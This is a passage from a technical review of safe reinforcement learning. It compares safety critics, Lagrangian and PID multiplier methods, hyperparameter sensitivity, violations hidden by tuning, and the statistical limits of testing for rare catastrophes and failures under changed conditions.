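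*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design in small environments. One shield learns the transition probabilities and updates them every 1,000 episodes, while an "oracle" shield applies the same method to the true probabilities. Any difference in violations between the two would come from having to learn the probabilities.

In other comparisons, the methods had different safety information, so the results don't isolate the effect of the method itself. In the JointSAC study, the learned filter used safety margins that the Lagrangian baselines lacked. CRABS used an exact specification of the unsafe states, while Recovery RL and SQRL had to learn which states were unsafe from recorded accidents.

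A fair test of Recovery RL against a filter would use the same pretrained recovery policy in both and change only the rule that triggers it. One version would use the critic's threshold, and the other would simulate the recovery policy's next steps. If both used the same recorded data, their uncounted violations would be equal, and the difference in their remaining violations would measure how much the simulator adds.

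## How much do the results depend on hyperparameters and tuning?

The published results depend a great deal on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as a discount factor or a risk threshold. Lagrangian methods seem more sensitive to them than Recovery RL. In the original Recovery RL tests, the best starting multiplier for the Lagrangian method ranged from 10 to 5,000 across tasks, while the best risk threshold for Recovery RL stayed between 0.05 and 0.35. A better update rule can make the multiplier easier to set, although not every team has found a benefit. Searching for good settings also causes violations, which the published counts generally leave out.

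### Threshold and discount factor in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested hyperparameter sensitivity on the block-lifting task, Object Extraction. They trained the model-based version of Recovery RL with several risk thresholds, and three baselines (a fixed reward penalty, the plain Lagrangian method and RCPO) with several values of λ. For each setting, they averaged the final numbers of successes and violations over ten runs. Recovery RL had relatively few violations and kept completing the task over a range of thresholds, while the baselines' results changed more with λ.

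The discount factor was fixed while the threshold varied, which probably helped. With a discount factor of 0.85, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 only moves the earliest possible start of recovery from six to eight steps before an inevitable violation. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 at a threshold of 0.35 would move it to 104 steps. The researchers limit their claim to the discount factors they considered.

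The test covers only one task, on which the model-based version did especially well, and it omits the model-free version and SQRL. It also compares a threshold, which lies between 0 and 1, with a penalty, which can be any positive number, so each method's apparent sensitivity depends on how far the researchers moved its setting.

SafeRL-Kit and CRABS both tested Recovery RL with settings outside the original range, and it did badly in each. But both studies also changed the data the critic learned from, so the settings may explain only part of the poor results.

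### The best penalty varies between tasks

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the starting value of λ strongly affected the Lagrangian method, so they tuned it heavily for each task. The table shows the values they chose for the three baselines:

| Task | Lagrangian method | RCPO | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Navigation 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
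| Maze | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Object Extraction | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Image Maze | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Surgical robot | 1,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The starting value of λ matters even though the Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training, because a run that starts far from a good value may end before λ reaches it. The critic's estimates lie between 0 and 1, so a plain gradient update can't change λ by more than its learning rate. If the learning rate were 0.001, for example, λ would need at least 4.99 million updates to rise from 10 to 5,000.

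Part of the variation comes from reward scale. In the first two navigation tasks, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, or about −50 per step at the start, while in Object Extraction it is −1 per step. A penalty that outweighs the reward in one task may hardly matter in the other. A risk threshold doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the probability of an accident.

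Scale can't explain everything, though. Navigation 1 and 2 have the same reward and starting area, yet the best λ for the Lagrangian method was 5,000 on Navigation 1 and 1,000 on Navigation 2, and the reverse for RCPO. Either the two methods need different penalties on these tasks, or a wide range of values works about equally well and the best one differed by chance.

### The failure limit in CSC

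Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained CSC on all five of their tasks with several values of χ, the limit on the probability of failing in an episode. A lower χ reduced the average number of failures per episode in every task but made the reward rise more slowly. Unlike most hyperparameters, χ has no single best value, because it represents how much risk the designer accepts.

The authors see the slower learning as agreement with their Theorem 2, which bounds how much reward the agent loses. The bound contains the average multiplier times a constant K, where

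K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)².

With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600. Lowering χ from 0.03 to 0 raises the first term by 0.03, which is negligible by comparison. The multiplier is a more likely cause, because a stricter limit keeps the multiplier higher, so the policy gives more weight to avoiding failures and less to the task.

χ also sets the threshold for rejecting actions, but in the practical version of CSC this probably has little effect on which action the agent takes.

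### How conservative should a critic be?

Two studies varied how strongly a critic overestimates risk, with different results. In the CSC experiments, changing the strength of the conservative term, α, from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that conservatism mattered. Their method, SPOWL, plans with a learned world model and estimates future cost with five networks. They tried three ways of combining the five estimates into a training target:

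- the maximum, which led to overestimation and worse solutions,
- the minimum, which led to underestimation and dangerous violations,
- the average, which avoided both problems and which they kept.

Using the maximum in the policy's training objective generally made the agent safer than using the average. On PointGoal2 and PointPush1, however, the maximum lowered the reward without making the agent any safer.

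The way each method uses its estimates may explain the difference. CSC picks the action with the lowest estimate, so adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change its choice. SPOWL compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit of 0.1 when it trains its policy, so the same increase makes the policy look less safe and raises the penalty.

### Why a slow multiplier overshoots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) studied the multiplier's learning rate in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They point out that the ordinary Lagrangian update adds up all past differences between the cost and its limit, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier can therefore keep rising after the cost has started to fall.

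Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost is 25 when λ is 0. The pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10 in each batch and the penalty lowers it by 10λ, so the two balance at λ = 1. The "integral only" columns use the ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.02. The last two columns add 0.05 times the current excess over the limit to λ:

| Batch | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
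|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.20 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.01 | 37 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 43 | 1.81 | 31 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.00 | 26 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 24 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.18 | 24 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 36 | 0.22 | 25 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary update, the cost returns to 25 in batch 7, but by then the multiplier λ is twice as high as it needs to be. The agent becomes far too cautious and its cost drops to 3. λ then falls so low that the agent starts violating the constraint again. The multiplier always lags the cost by about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag and describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

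They also explain the effect mathematically. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost, a simplified version of the ordinary method follows the equation

ẍ + Aẋ + α·g·∇g = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit and Aẋ acts as friction. If there is little friction, the policy swings past the limit and back again. A proportional term of strength β changes the friction from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added part can never be negative, so it can damp the swings.

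### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replaced the ordinary update with a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess over the limit, and I is the running sum of past excesses, which can't go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The researcher chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method, with K_I as the learning rate.

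The derivative term can act before a violation. Suppose the cost rises from 5 to 15, still below the limit of 25, with I = 0, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1. The proportional term contributes −0.5 and the derivative term 1, so λ is 0.5 and already penalizes the agent for cost. With the ordinary method, λ would still be 0.

The team tested these rules with PPO on four Safety Gym environments: PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2. They tried a wide range of K_I values, with four runs for each setting. They measured safety by adding up the excess over the limit throughout training, which is CRAX's cumulative violation without the normalisation.

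On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, the ordinary method oscillated when the integral gain, K_I, was low. Raising K_I shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but reward fell. With a proportional term added, most of the swings shrank to the level of noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1, which gives a thousandfold range of usable values. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced violations when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

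A test on DoggoButton1 shows why a fast-changing multiplier lowers reward. With an integral gain (K_I) of 0.1, the multiplier λ swung between very low and very high values, so in many updates the policy learned almost only about reward or almost only about cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was fairly steady and the policy could learn about reward in every update. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on this task. The cost limit was 200, eight times Safety Gym's usual limit, so the test doesn't show how well the method works under strict limits.

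*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a multiplier that reacts as fast as possible. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c). If λ can be anything from 0 to 100 and d is 25, the best λ is 0 at a cost of 24.9 and 100 at a cost of 25.1. The paper attributes this jump to the objective itself, since it occurs even when the cost estimates are exact.

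Adding a quadratic term, (μ/2)λ², removes the jump. The best λ is then (c − d)/μ when the cost c is above the limit d and 0 otherwise, so the penalty grows smoothly with the excess. Used alone, however, this rule penalises the agent only while it is over the limit. If holding the cost steady requires λ = 1 and μ is 10, the cost settles at 35 instead of the limit of 25. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in their controller to remove this kind of lasting excess.

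### Rewards on different scales

PID control doesn't remove the problem of reward scale. If all rewards are ten times larger, the best λ is also ten times larger, and the gains have to grow by the same factor for training to proceed in the same way. Stooke and colleagues suggest multiplying the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

the ratio of the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. At λ = 1, reward and cost then have equal influence on the policy, whatever units the designer used.

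They tested this by multiplying the rewards in Safety Gym by 0.1, 1 and 10. On PointGoal1, the three learning curves differed widely without the correction and were nearly identical with it. The correction might also have narrowed the range of multipliers that the Lagrangian method needed in the Recovery RL tests, but those tests used the uncorrected version. Recovery RL may therefore have seemed easier to tune partly because it was compared with a Lagrangian method that lacked a simple fix.

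### Does PID control help in other studies?

Stooke and colleagues set the PID controller's gains by hand and compared it mainly with their own version of the ordinary Lagrangian method. Independent results are mixed. In CRAX, the PID version had fewer violations during training than PPO-Lagrangian, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

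On that paper's Car Goal task, the average cost per episode during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian update, and both earned the same reward. However, the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control, compared with at least 64 with the ordinary update. The PID controller used K_P = 0.1, less than half the smallest value in the main tests by Stooke and colleagues, which may have weakened its effect. On the Reacher task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

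Researchers still treat the multiplier, λ, as a problem. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested eight tasks and found the trade-off between reward and cost highly sensitive to λ. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the OmniSafe software library, warns that the agent may earn little reward if the starting multiplier or its learning rate is too large, and may violate the constraint if they are too small. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. The controller estimates unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them, but the paper tests it only in simulation.

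### Does a stricter cost limit make an agent safer?

A designer who wants fewer violations can simply lower the cost limit. Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25 on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 5 million steps each. Each cell in the table gives the reward and cost per episode at the end, followed by the cost rate over the whole of training:

| Task | Limit of 2 | Limit of 25 |
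|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 8.5 / 13.5 / 0.022 | 14.5 / 19.7 / 0.036 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.8 / 35.9 / 0.040 | 2.0 / 33.7 / 0.057 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 / 33.5 / 0.012 | 4.4 / 24.2 / 0.028 |
| PointButton1 | 0.2 / 43.7 / 0.040 | 3.7 / 33.6 / 0.039 |
| CarGoal1 | 3.5 / 7.5 / 0.021 | 18.4 / 30.5 / 0.035 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0 / 0 / 0.025 | 0 / 21.8 / 0.038 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 / 0 / 0.022 | 5.1 / 23.6 / 0.064 |

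Latyshev and colleagues write that the cost limit of 2 gave the worst results for both reward and safety, but their table supports this only for reward. The stricter limit lowered reward on six of the seven tasks, and reward on the seventh was zero under both limits. Final cost was lower on four tasks and higher on three, but those three increases were smaller than the spread in the results. The cost rate was lower on six tasks and about 38% lower on average.

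The stricter limit therefore reduced violations during training, but it also greatly reduced reward and didn't achieve the intended level of safety. The final cost was above 2 on five of the seven tasks, and on the other two the agent had learned to do almost nothing.

Latyshev and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they set a fixed limit of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 on the predicted cost of a plan. If the limit was too low, the agent hardly explored and learned little, while at higher limits violations rose steeply. Early in training, the cost critic predicted high costs for nearly every plan because the policy was still unsafe. The agent began to improve only once these predictions fell below the limit.

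A general difficulty with fixed thresholds on learned estimates is that the critic changes during training, so the same action may fail the test early and pass it later. SPOWL avoids a fixed threshold by predicting the cost of several plans that follow the current policy and using their average as the limit. If those plans have an average predicted cost of 8, the planner looks for plans with a predicted cost of 8 or less and at least their average reward. The limit falls as the policy becomes safer.

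### Did every method get a fair chance?

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method on the ratio of successes to violations, the same measure they reported, but they didn't tune the methods equally. They chose the critic's settings to suit Recovery RL, then tuned only λ for the plain Lagrangian method and RCPO. SQRL took its critic settings from Recovery RL and its λ from the Lagrangian method, so they never searched for the combination that suited SQRL best.

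The ratio is also a noisy measure to tune on, because a single violation can halve it. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings with one run each, and each run has a 10% chance of no violations. The chance that at least one setting has a perfect run is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. That setting will look several times better than the rest, although it isn't. New runs with the chosen setting would give an unbiased result, but the team would still have learned nothing about which setting is best.

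Other studies instead use the same settings for every method. *EigenSafe* (2025) describes using identical hyperparameter values for all its baselines as a way to ensure fairness. Identical settings are easy to check, but they favour whichever method they suit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the Q-ensembles baseline the same values as CSC for the settings the two methods shared, and subtracted 10 points per failure in their fixed-penalty baseline. In the Recovery RL tests, the best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000. The rewards were on different scales, so 10 may have been reasonable for some of the five CSC tasks, but it was unlikely to be the best value for all of them.

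The original tests of CSC and Recovery RL used between three and ten runs per method, and such small numbers make both approaches less reliable. If confidence intervals are as wide as those in CRAX, a team that compares two settings with five runs each can't reliably detect a 10% difference.

Differences in the data that methods receive can matter more than differences in tuning. In the DEA-RRL tests, the Lagrangian baseline had no recorded data, so it started with no examples of danger, and no choice of multiplier could have made up for that during the first episodes.

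### Violations during tuning

In safe reinforcement learning, unlike most machine learning, trying more settings can cause safety violations as well as use computing time. Suppose researchers try 20 settings, with an average of 500 violations each, and their paper reports only the 500 violations from the final run. The search adds 10,000 violations, so the paper reports less than 5% of the 10,500 total. With three runs per setting, the search would add 30,000.

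Safety violations during tuning matter when researchers use violation counts to predict what would happen on a real robot, but not if the method will only ever train in simulation. In the surgical robot tests, the Lagrangian method started with λ = 1,000. If the team found this value by trying others on the robot, the instrument probably hit obstacles in those trials too.

One solution is to tune where violations do no harm. Srinivasan and colleagues chose SQRL's threshold and discount factor during pretraining for this reason. This works only if the best settings carry over to the real task. A risk threshold is more likely to carry over than a multiplier, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. But Thananjeyan and colleagues chose different thresholds for different tasks, so it may still need some adjustment.

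Counting violations during tuning can reverse a comparison. Suppose method A works with its default settings and has 500 violations in a run. Method B has 200 in its final run, but first needs a search over 20 settings, with an average of 500 violations each. A paper that reports only the final runs would rank B first, but if all the runs were done on a real robot, A would cause 500 violations and B 10,200.

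## What do the benchmarks leave unknown about rare catastrophes?

A catastrophe is an event so harmful that even one is unacceptable, such as a robot killing someone. The benchmarks provide almost no direct evidence on whether safety critics prevent rare catastrophes. Failures in the benchmark tasks are common, and most tests are far too short to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes. Other experiments help a little by showing that learned critics become less accurate when conditions change, and that a deliberate search can find failures that random testing usually misses.

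The papers that introduced safety critics tested them on failures that untrained agents cause often, such as falls, dropped cubes and toppled blocks. Srinivasan and colleagues nevertheless define safety as keeping the probability of a "catastrophic failure" below a threshold, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their critic to learn from a yes-or-no signal for catastrophic failures.

### How many failures does the critic see?

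In a safety critic's Bellman equation, the only evidence of risk is recorded failures, where the cost c is 1. If the data contain no failures, the target for each estimate is the next estimate multiplied by the discount factor. Repeated updates then shrink all the estimates towards 0, so no action's estimate exceeds the threshold. The extra term in CSC's loss would still raise some estimates, but for actions that the current policy favours, whether or not they are dangerous. A Lagrangian method does no better, because the measured cost is 0 and its multiplier therefore doesn't rise.

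In the original Safety Gym tests, a run with the Point robot had 10,000 episodes. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each episode, the chance that it never happens during the run is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%, leaving the critic with no example to learn from. A SpeedLimit run in SafeRL-Kit has about 1,000 episodes, which raises the chance of no catastrophe to about 90%. Learning from fewer episodes is usually an advantage, but it also makes the agent less likely to encounter a rare event in training.

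In another 37% of Point runs, the catastrophe happens exactly once. If the replay buffer holds the last million transitions and each update uses 256 of them, that failure appears in about one in every 3,900 updates, and it drops out of the buffer 1,000 episodes later. By comparison, between 1.8% and 17.3% of the transitions in Recovery RL's pretraining data contained a violation.

This argument applies to catastrophes with a rare trigger, such as a sensor fault or a child running into the road. A failure can also be rare because the agent has learned to avoid it. A walking robot falls constantly early in training, so its critic gets plenty of examples even if the trained robot hardly ever falls. Benchmark failures are mostly of this second type, so good results on them don't show that a critic can handle a rare trigger.

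Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that learning complex skills without any failures is "likely impossible". Failures are acceptable when they are falls in a simulator, but examples of a real catastrophe have to come from somewhere other than the agent's own experience.

Researchers could test the effect of rarity directly by varying only how often a hazard appears in a Safety Gym task, from one episode in 10 to one in 100 and one in 1,000, and comparing critics with Lagrangian methods at each frequency. A brief search found no published experiment that does this.

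CSC's test with a penalty for every step in a trap comes closest to addressing rare catastrophes, but it changes how early the agent gets a warning, not how common the traps are. More examples don't guarantee a good critic either. Recovery RL, for example, missed violations on the surgical robot.

### What can a test with no failures show?

If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n episodes would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

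The table applies this rule to three of the tests in the literature. *SEVI*, which adds an uncertainty estimate to a safety critic, used 100 test episodes for each simulated task:

| Test | Episodes per task | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| *SEVI*, simulated tasks | 100 | 3% |
| DEA-RRL | 500 | 0.6% |
| JointSAC | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
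| Needed to rule out 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.0001% |

In the DEA-RRL tests, for example, Recovery RL had no violations in 500 episodes on DynamicEnv. Its true failure rate could still be 0.6%, which is 60 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

Longer tests are practical in a fast simulator. At 1,000 steps per episode, 30,000 episodes take 30 million steps, while the agents in the main CRAX comparison trained for 500 million. The same test is much harder on a real robot. An episode of *SEVI*'s USB insertion task lasts up to 12 seconds, so 30,000 full-length episodes would take 100 hours, plus the time to reset the robot, and three million would take more than a year of continuous operation.

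The 3/n rule also assumes that the episodes are independent. JointSAC's 1,500 episodes came from only five trained policies, as did *SEVI*'s 100. Episodes with the same policy share whatever that policy learned or failed to learn.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that fails in 20% of episodes, while the other nine produce policies that never fail. The average failure rate is 2%. If researchers trained a new policy for each of 1,500 episodes, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in a trillion. If they trained five policies and tested each for 300 episodes, the chance would be 59%, because that is the probability that all five policies are ones that never fail (0.9⁵).

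The number of policies tested limits what a test can show about a training method. If five training runs all produce safe policies, up to 45% of all runs could still produce unsafe ones, at 95% confidence. Running more episodes with the same five policies wouldn't lower this figure. It would only improve the estimate of each policy's failure rate. For any one policy, 300 episodes without a failure give an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate per episode.

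### Cost limits and severity

Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 on average cost per episode allows 250,000 unsafe steps in a Point run. A catastrophe with a cost of 1 that happens once in 10,000 episodes adds only 0.0001 to that average, so an agent could meet the limit without doing anything to prevent the catastrophe.

Ray and colleagues chose to give every type of accident the same cost in their benchmark tests. The software also gives a separate cost for each type of hazard, and users can change the cost functions. A designer could make hitting a vase cost 1 and hitting a person cost far more.

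Assigning a very high cost to a very rare event creates another problem. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in an episode would have to cost 250,000 to bring the average cost per episode to the limit of 25 on its own. Ray and colleagues updated the policy after every 30 episodes (30,000 steps), so 99.7% of batches would contain no such event. If a batch contained one, its average cost would be about 8,300. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier would jump by 83 and then fall by only 0.25 per batch.

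A Point run has only 333 batches. The agent would therefore ignore the danger until the first catastrophe, then be extremely cautious for much or all of the rest of the run. A critic trained on this cost would also have only one enormous value to learn from, with zeros everywhere else. Raising the cost can make the objective reflect how bad an event is, but it doesn't provide more examples of the event.

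### Survival instead of a budget

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) constrain the agent's chance of "surviving" instead of its total cost. They argue that a budget on total cost suits quantities that add up, such as fuel or exposure, but is less suitable for limits that apply at every step, such as the maximum force on a joint.

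Each step has a continuation probability

α = exp(−λc),

where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how much violations matter. For a safe step, c is 0 and α is 1. After a violation, all later rewards count for less, as if the agent might have died. The constraint requires the probability of surviving until a randomly chosen time to be at least ρ. If G is the total cost up to that time, the two criteria are

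survival = E[exp(−λG)] and expected cost = E[G].

Here are three policies with λ = 0.1, ignoring the random time and counting the cost of a whole episode:

| Policy | Average cost | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40, none in the others | 25 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 10,000, none in the others | 0.1 | 0.9999 |

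A cost limit treats the first two policies as equally safe, but a survival constraint strongly favours the policy with violations in one episode out of 40. That preference makes sense if any unsafe step could be fatal, because the other policy takes that risk in every episode, but it makes less sense if harm adds up with each unsafe step. If the bad episode had 100,000 unsafe steps instead of 1,000, the average cost would rise to 2,500, while survival would stay at 0.975. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival can stay the same while the expected cost grows without limit.

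At ordinary settings, neither criterion excludes the policy that has a disaster in one episode out of 10,000. A designer could require a survival probability above 0.9999, but by the 3/n rule, checking it would take tens of thousands of episodes. The random time also gives little weight to late violations. With γ = 0.99, it has a 0.7% chance of falling at step 500 or later, so a catastrophe at step 500 would barely lower the survival probability.

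Milosevic and colleagues tested two survival-based methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. One method builds on SAC and the other on MPO, a similar off-policy algorithm. They wanted to know when training for survival also keeps the agent within a cost budget d. In theory, it does if the total cost up to the random time follows an exponential distribution, because survival of at least 1/(1 + λd) then guarantees an expected discounted cost of at most d.

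The Ant and HalfCheetah tasks came closest to meeting this condition. The car's Button task didn't meet it, and there the SAC version with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. On the Point robot's Goal task, neither method met the limit after 1 million steps. After 3 million, the SAC version had an average cost of 23.3 with a spread of 11.4, so some runs probably still exceeded the limit of 25.

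These tests use the benchmark's standard costs, so they compare two ways of judging familiar violations and provide little evidence about rare ones. The method discourages violations but doesn't block any action. The authors recommend adding shields or similar methods, or using those instead, where an agent must never take certain actions.

### What happens when conditions change?

Safety Gym's training and test layouts come from the same distribution, so an agent meets new arrangements of familiar hazards but never a new type of hazard. Ray and colleagues note that users can easily separate training layouts from test layouts, and they suggest two harder tests. In one, an agent trains on level 1 of a task and then moves to level 2, which has different safety requirements. In the other, the safety requirements stay the same but the task changes, and the agent may forget what it learned about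 safety.

*SEVI* directly tests safety critics in changed conditions. It uses two simulated tasks, one where a robot arm removes a block from a stack and one where it fits a nut onto a peg, and a third task where a real arm plugs in a USB connector. The researchers changed the appearance and set-up of the simulated tasks. For the real arm, they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. They measured how well each critic separated safe runs from unsafe ones.

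The table compares a plain critic like SQRL's with *SEVI*'s critic, which also estimates its own uncertainty. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic detects and the share of safe runs that it correctly accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell shows the result in familiar conditions, then in changed ones:

| Task | Plain critic: balanced accuracy | Plain critic: unsafe runs detected | With uncertainty: balanced accuracy | With uncertainty: unsafe runs detected |
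|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.85 → 0.66 | 77% → 61% | 0.93 → 0.80 | 92% → 73% |
| Nut | 0.52 → 0.49 | 23% → 38% | 0.75 → 0.65 | 66% → 48% |
| USB connector | 0.70 → 0.58 | 58% → 51% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 82% → 57% |

Both critics became less accurate on every task when conditions changed. On the nut task, the plain critic then did no better than guessing. It detected more unsafe runs than before, but it also rejected many more safe ones. The critic with an uncertainty estimate was better throughout, but still missed 27% to 52% of the unsafe runs after the change.

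*SEVI* switches to a recovery policy if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high, so the robot can back away from an unfamiliar situation even if the critic was never trained on a failure there. On the USB task, this led to an average of 15 unsafe events during training, compared with 32 when using the risk estimate alone. But it works only when danger looks unfamiliar. A worn brake on an ordinary road might not raise the critic's uncertainty. Setting the two thresholds also required 50 failed runs per task, which the researchers couldn't collect for a catastrophe.

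Lagrangian methods have similar problems. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient and then tested it on nine others whose bodies responded differently. None of the eight algorithms uses a safety critic to filter actions.

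The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed within a safe range. For seven of the eight algorithms, this share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, for example, it fell from 85% to 75%. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in the safe range only 37% to 39% of the time, for both the original and the new patients.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose for the next few hours and discourages doses that seem likely to push it out of range. With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose 14 percentage points for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, but only 4 for those without a pump, whose glucose levels also became more variable. The researchers warn that extreme events, such as an unannounced meal or acute stress, could make the shield's predictions wrong, and call for tests with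 rare events. Time in range is also an average, so one dangerous drop in glucose would hardly change it.

Other studies use similar designs. *SAFTER* (2026) tests safety filters on obstacle maps that differ slightly, moderately or greatly from the training maps. It reports higher success rates for its own filter on new maps, although the robot generally took longer than with filters that use only the current state. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) varies one simulator parameter in steps away from its training value and runs ten episodes at each setting. Ten episodes can reveal a large loss of safety, but even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

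### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a search for starting conditions that make a trained agent fail. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After almost 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

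It would take more than 300,000 episodes of random testing to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall. That is longer than the whole training run, so in a normal test the humanoid would probably have appeared never to fall.

The search relies on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. A neural network learns to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. The program then draws many possible starts, runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the typical number of episodes until the first failure, as the median over five agents:

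| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car | 1,000 | 5 |

Guided tests can also estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, if testers correct for including difficult cases more often than they normally occur. Suppose 0.1% of starts are difficult, and the agent fails in 5% of those but never in the others. Its true failure rate is 0.005%, so 1,000 random tests would probably find no failures. If half of the 1,000 tests use difficult starts, about 25 will fail. Difficult starts are 500 times as common in these tests as in normal use, so each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then 25 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.005%, which matches the true rate.

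With this approach, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. After random testing, 36 of the agents had never failed, so those results gave no basis for choosing between them. Guided testing found one more than three times as reliable as the agent chosen by random testing.

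The method can only find failures similar to those of the weaker agents. It draws its starts from the training distribution, so it doesn't search for new types of danger. An even simpler approach, replaying the starts that had caused failures in training, found no failures in one of the humanoid agents, because the agent had learned to handle all of those cases while still failing in others. A safety critic that learned only from such cases could miss the other failures too.

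Later studies guide the search in other ways. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program looks for likely ways to make the first one fail. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) added a model of which driving situations people consider critical, and the search then found scenarios with more safety violations. *RADIUM* (2024) starts with likely failures, moves on to rarer and more severe ones, and repairs the policy along the way. In experiments, both the predicted failures and the repairs carried over to real robots.

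Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that many testing methods look for low rewards, which rarely helps with a well-trained agent. For example, when an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful test has the same reward. Their method tests the hardest cases first, such as a cart that starts at high speed, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. It needed less than half as many tests as random testing. The even spread matters because some agents fail only at isolated points, and an agent can succeed at a hard task but fail at an easier one.

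All of these searches can miss failures. *RADIUM* notes that correcting for biased sampling becomes difficult when there are many variables and failures are sparse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a related problem with language models, where a search that neglects one type of failure can badly misestimate how often they produce harmful text. The 3/n rule doesn't apply when one of these searches finds no failures, because the tests aren't a random sample of normal use.

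Uesato and colleagues tested agents that had no safety critic. Running the same search for failures on agents trained with Recovery RL, CSC and a Lagrangian method would show how often each still fails when ordinary tests no longer find any.

### What can common failures teach?

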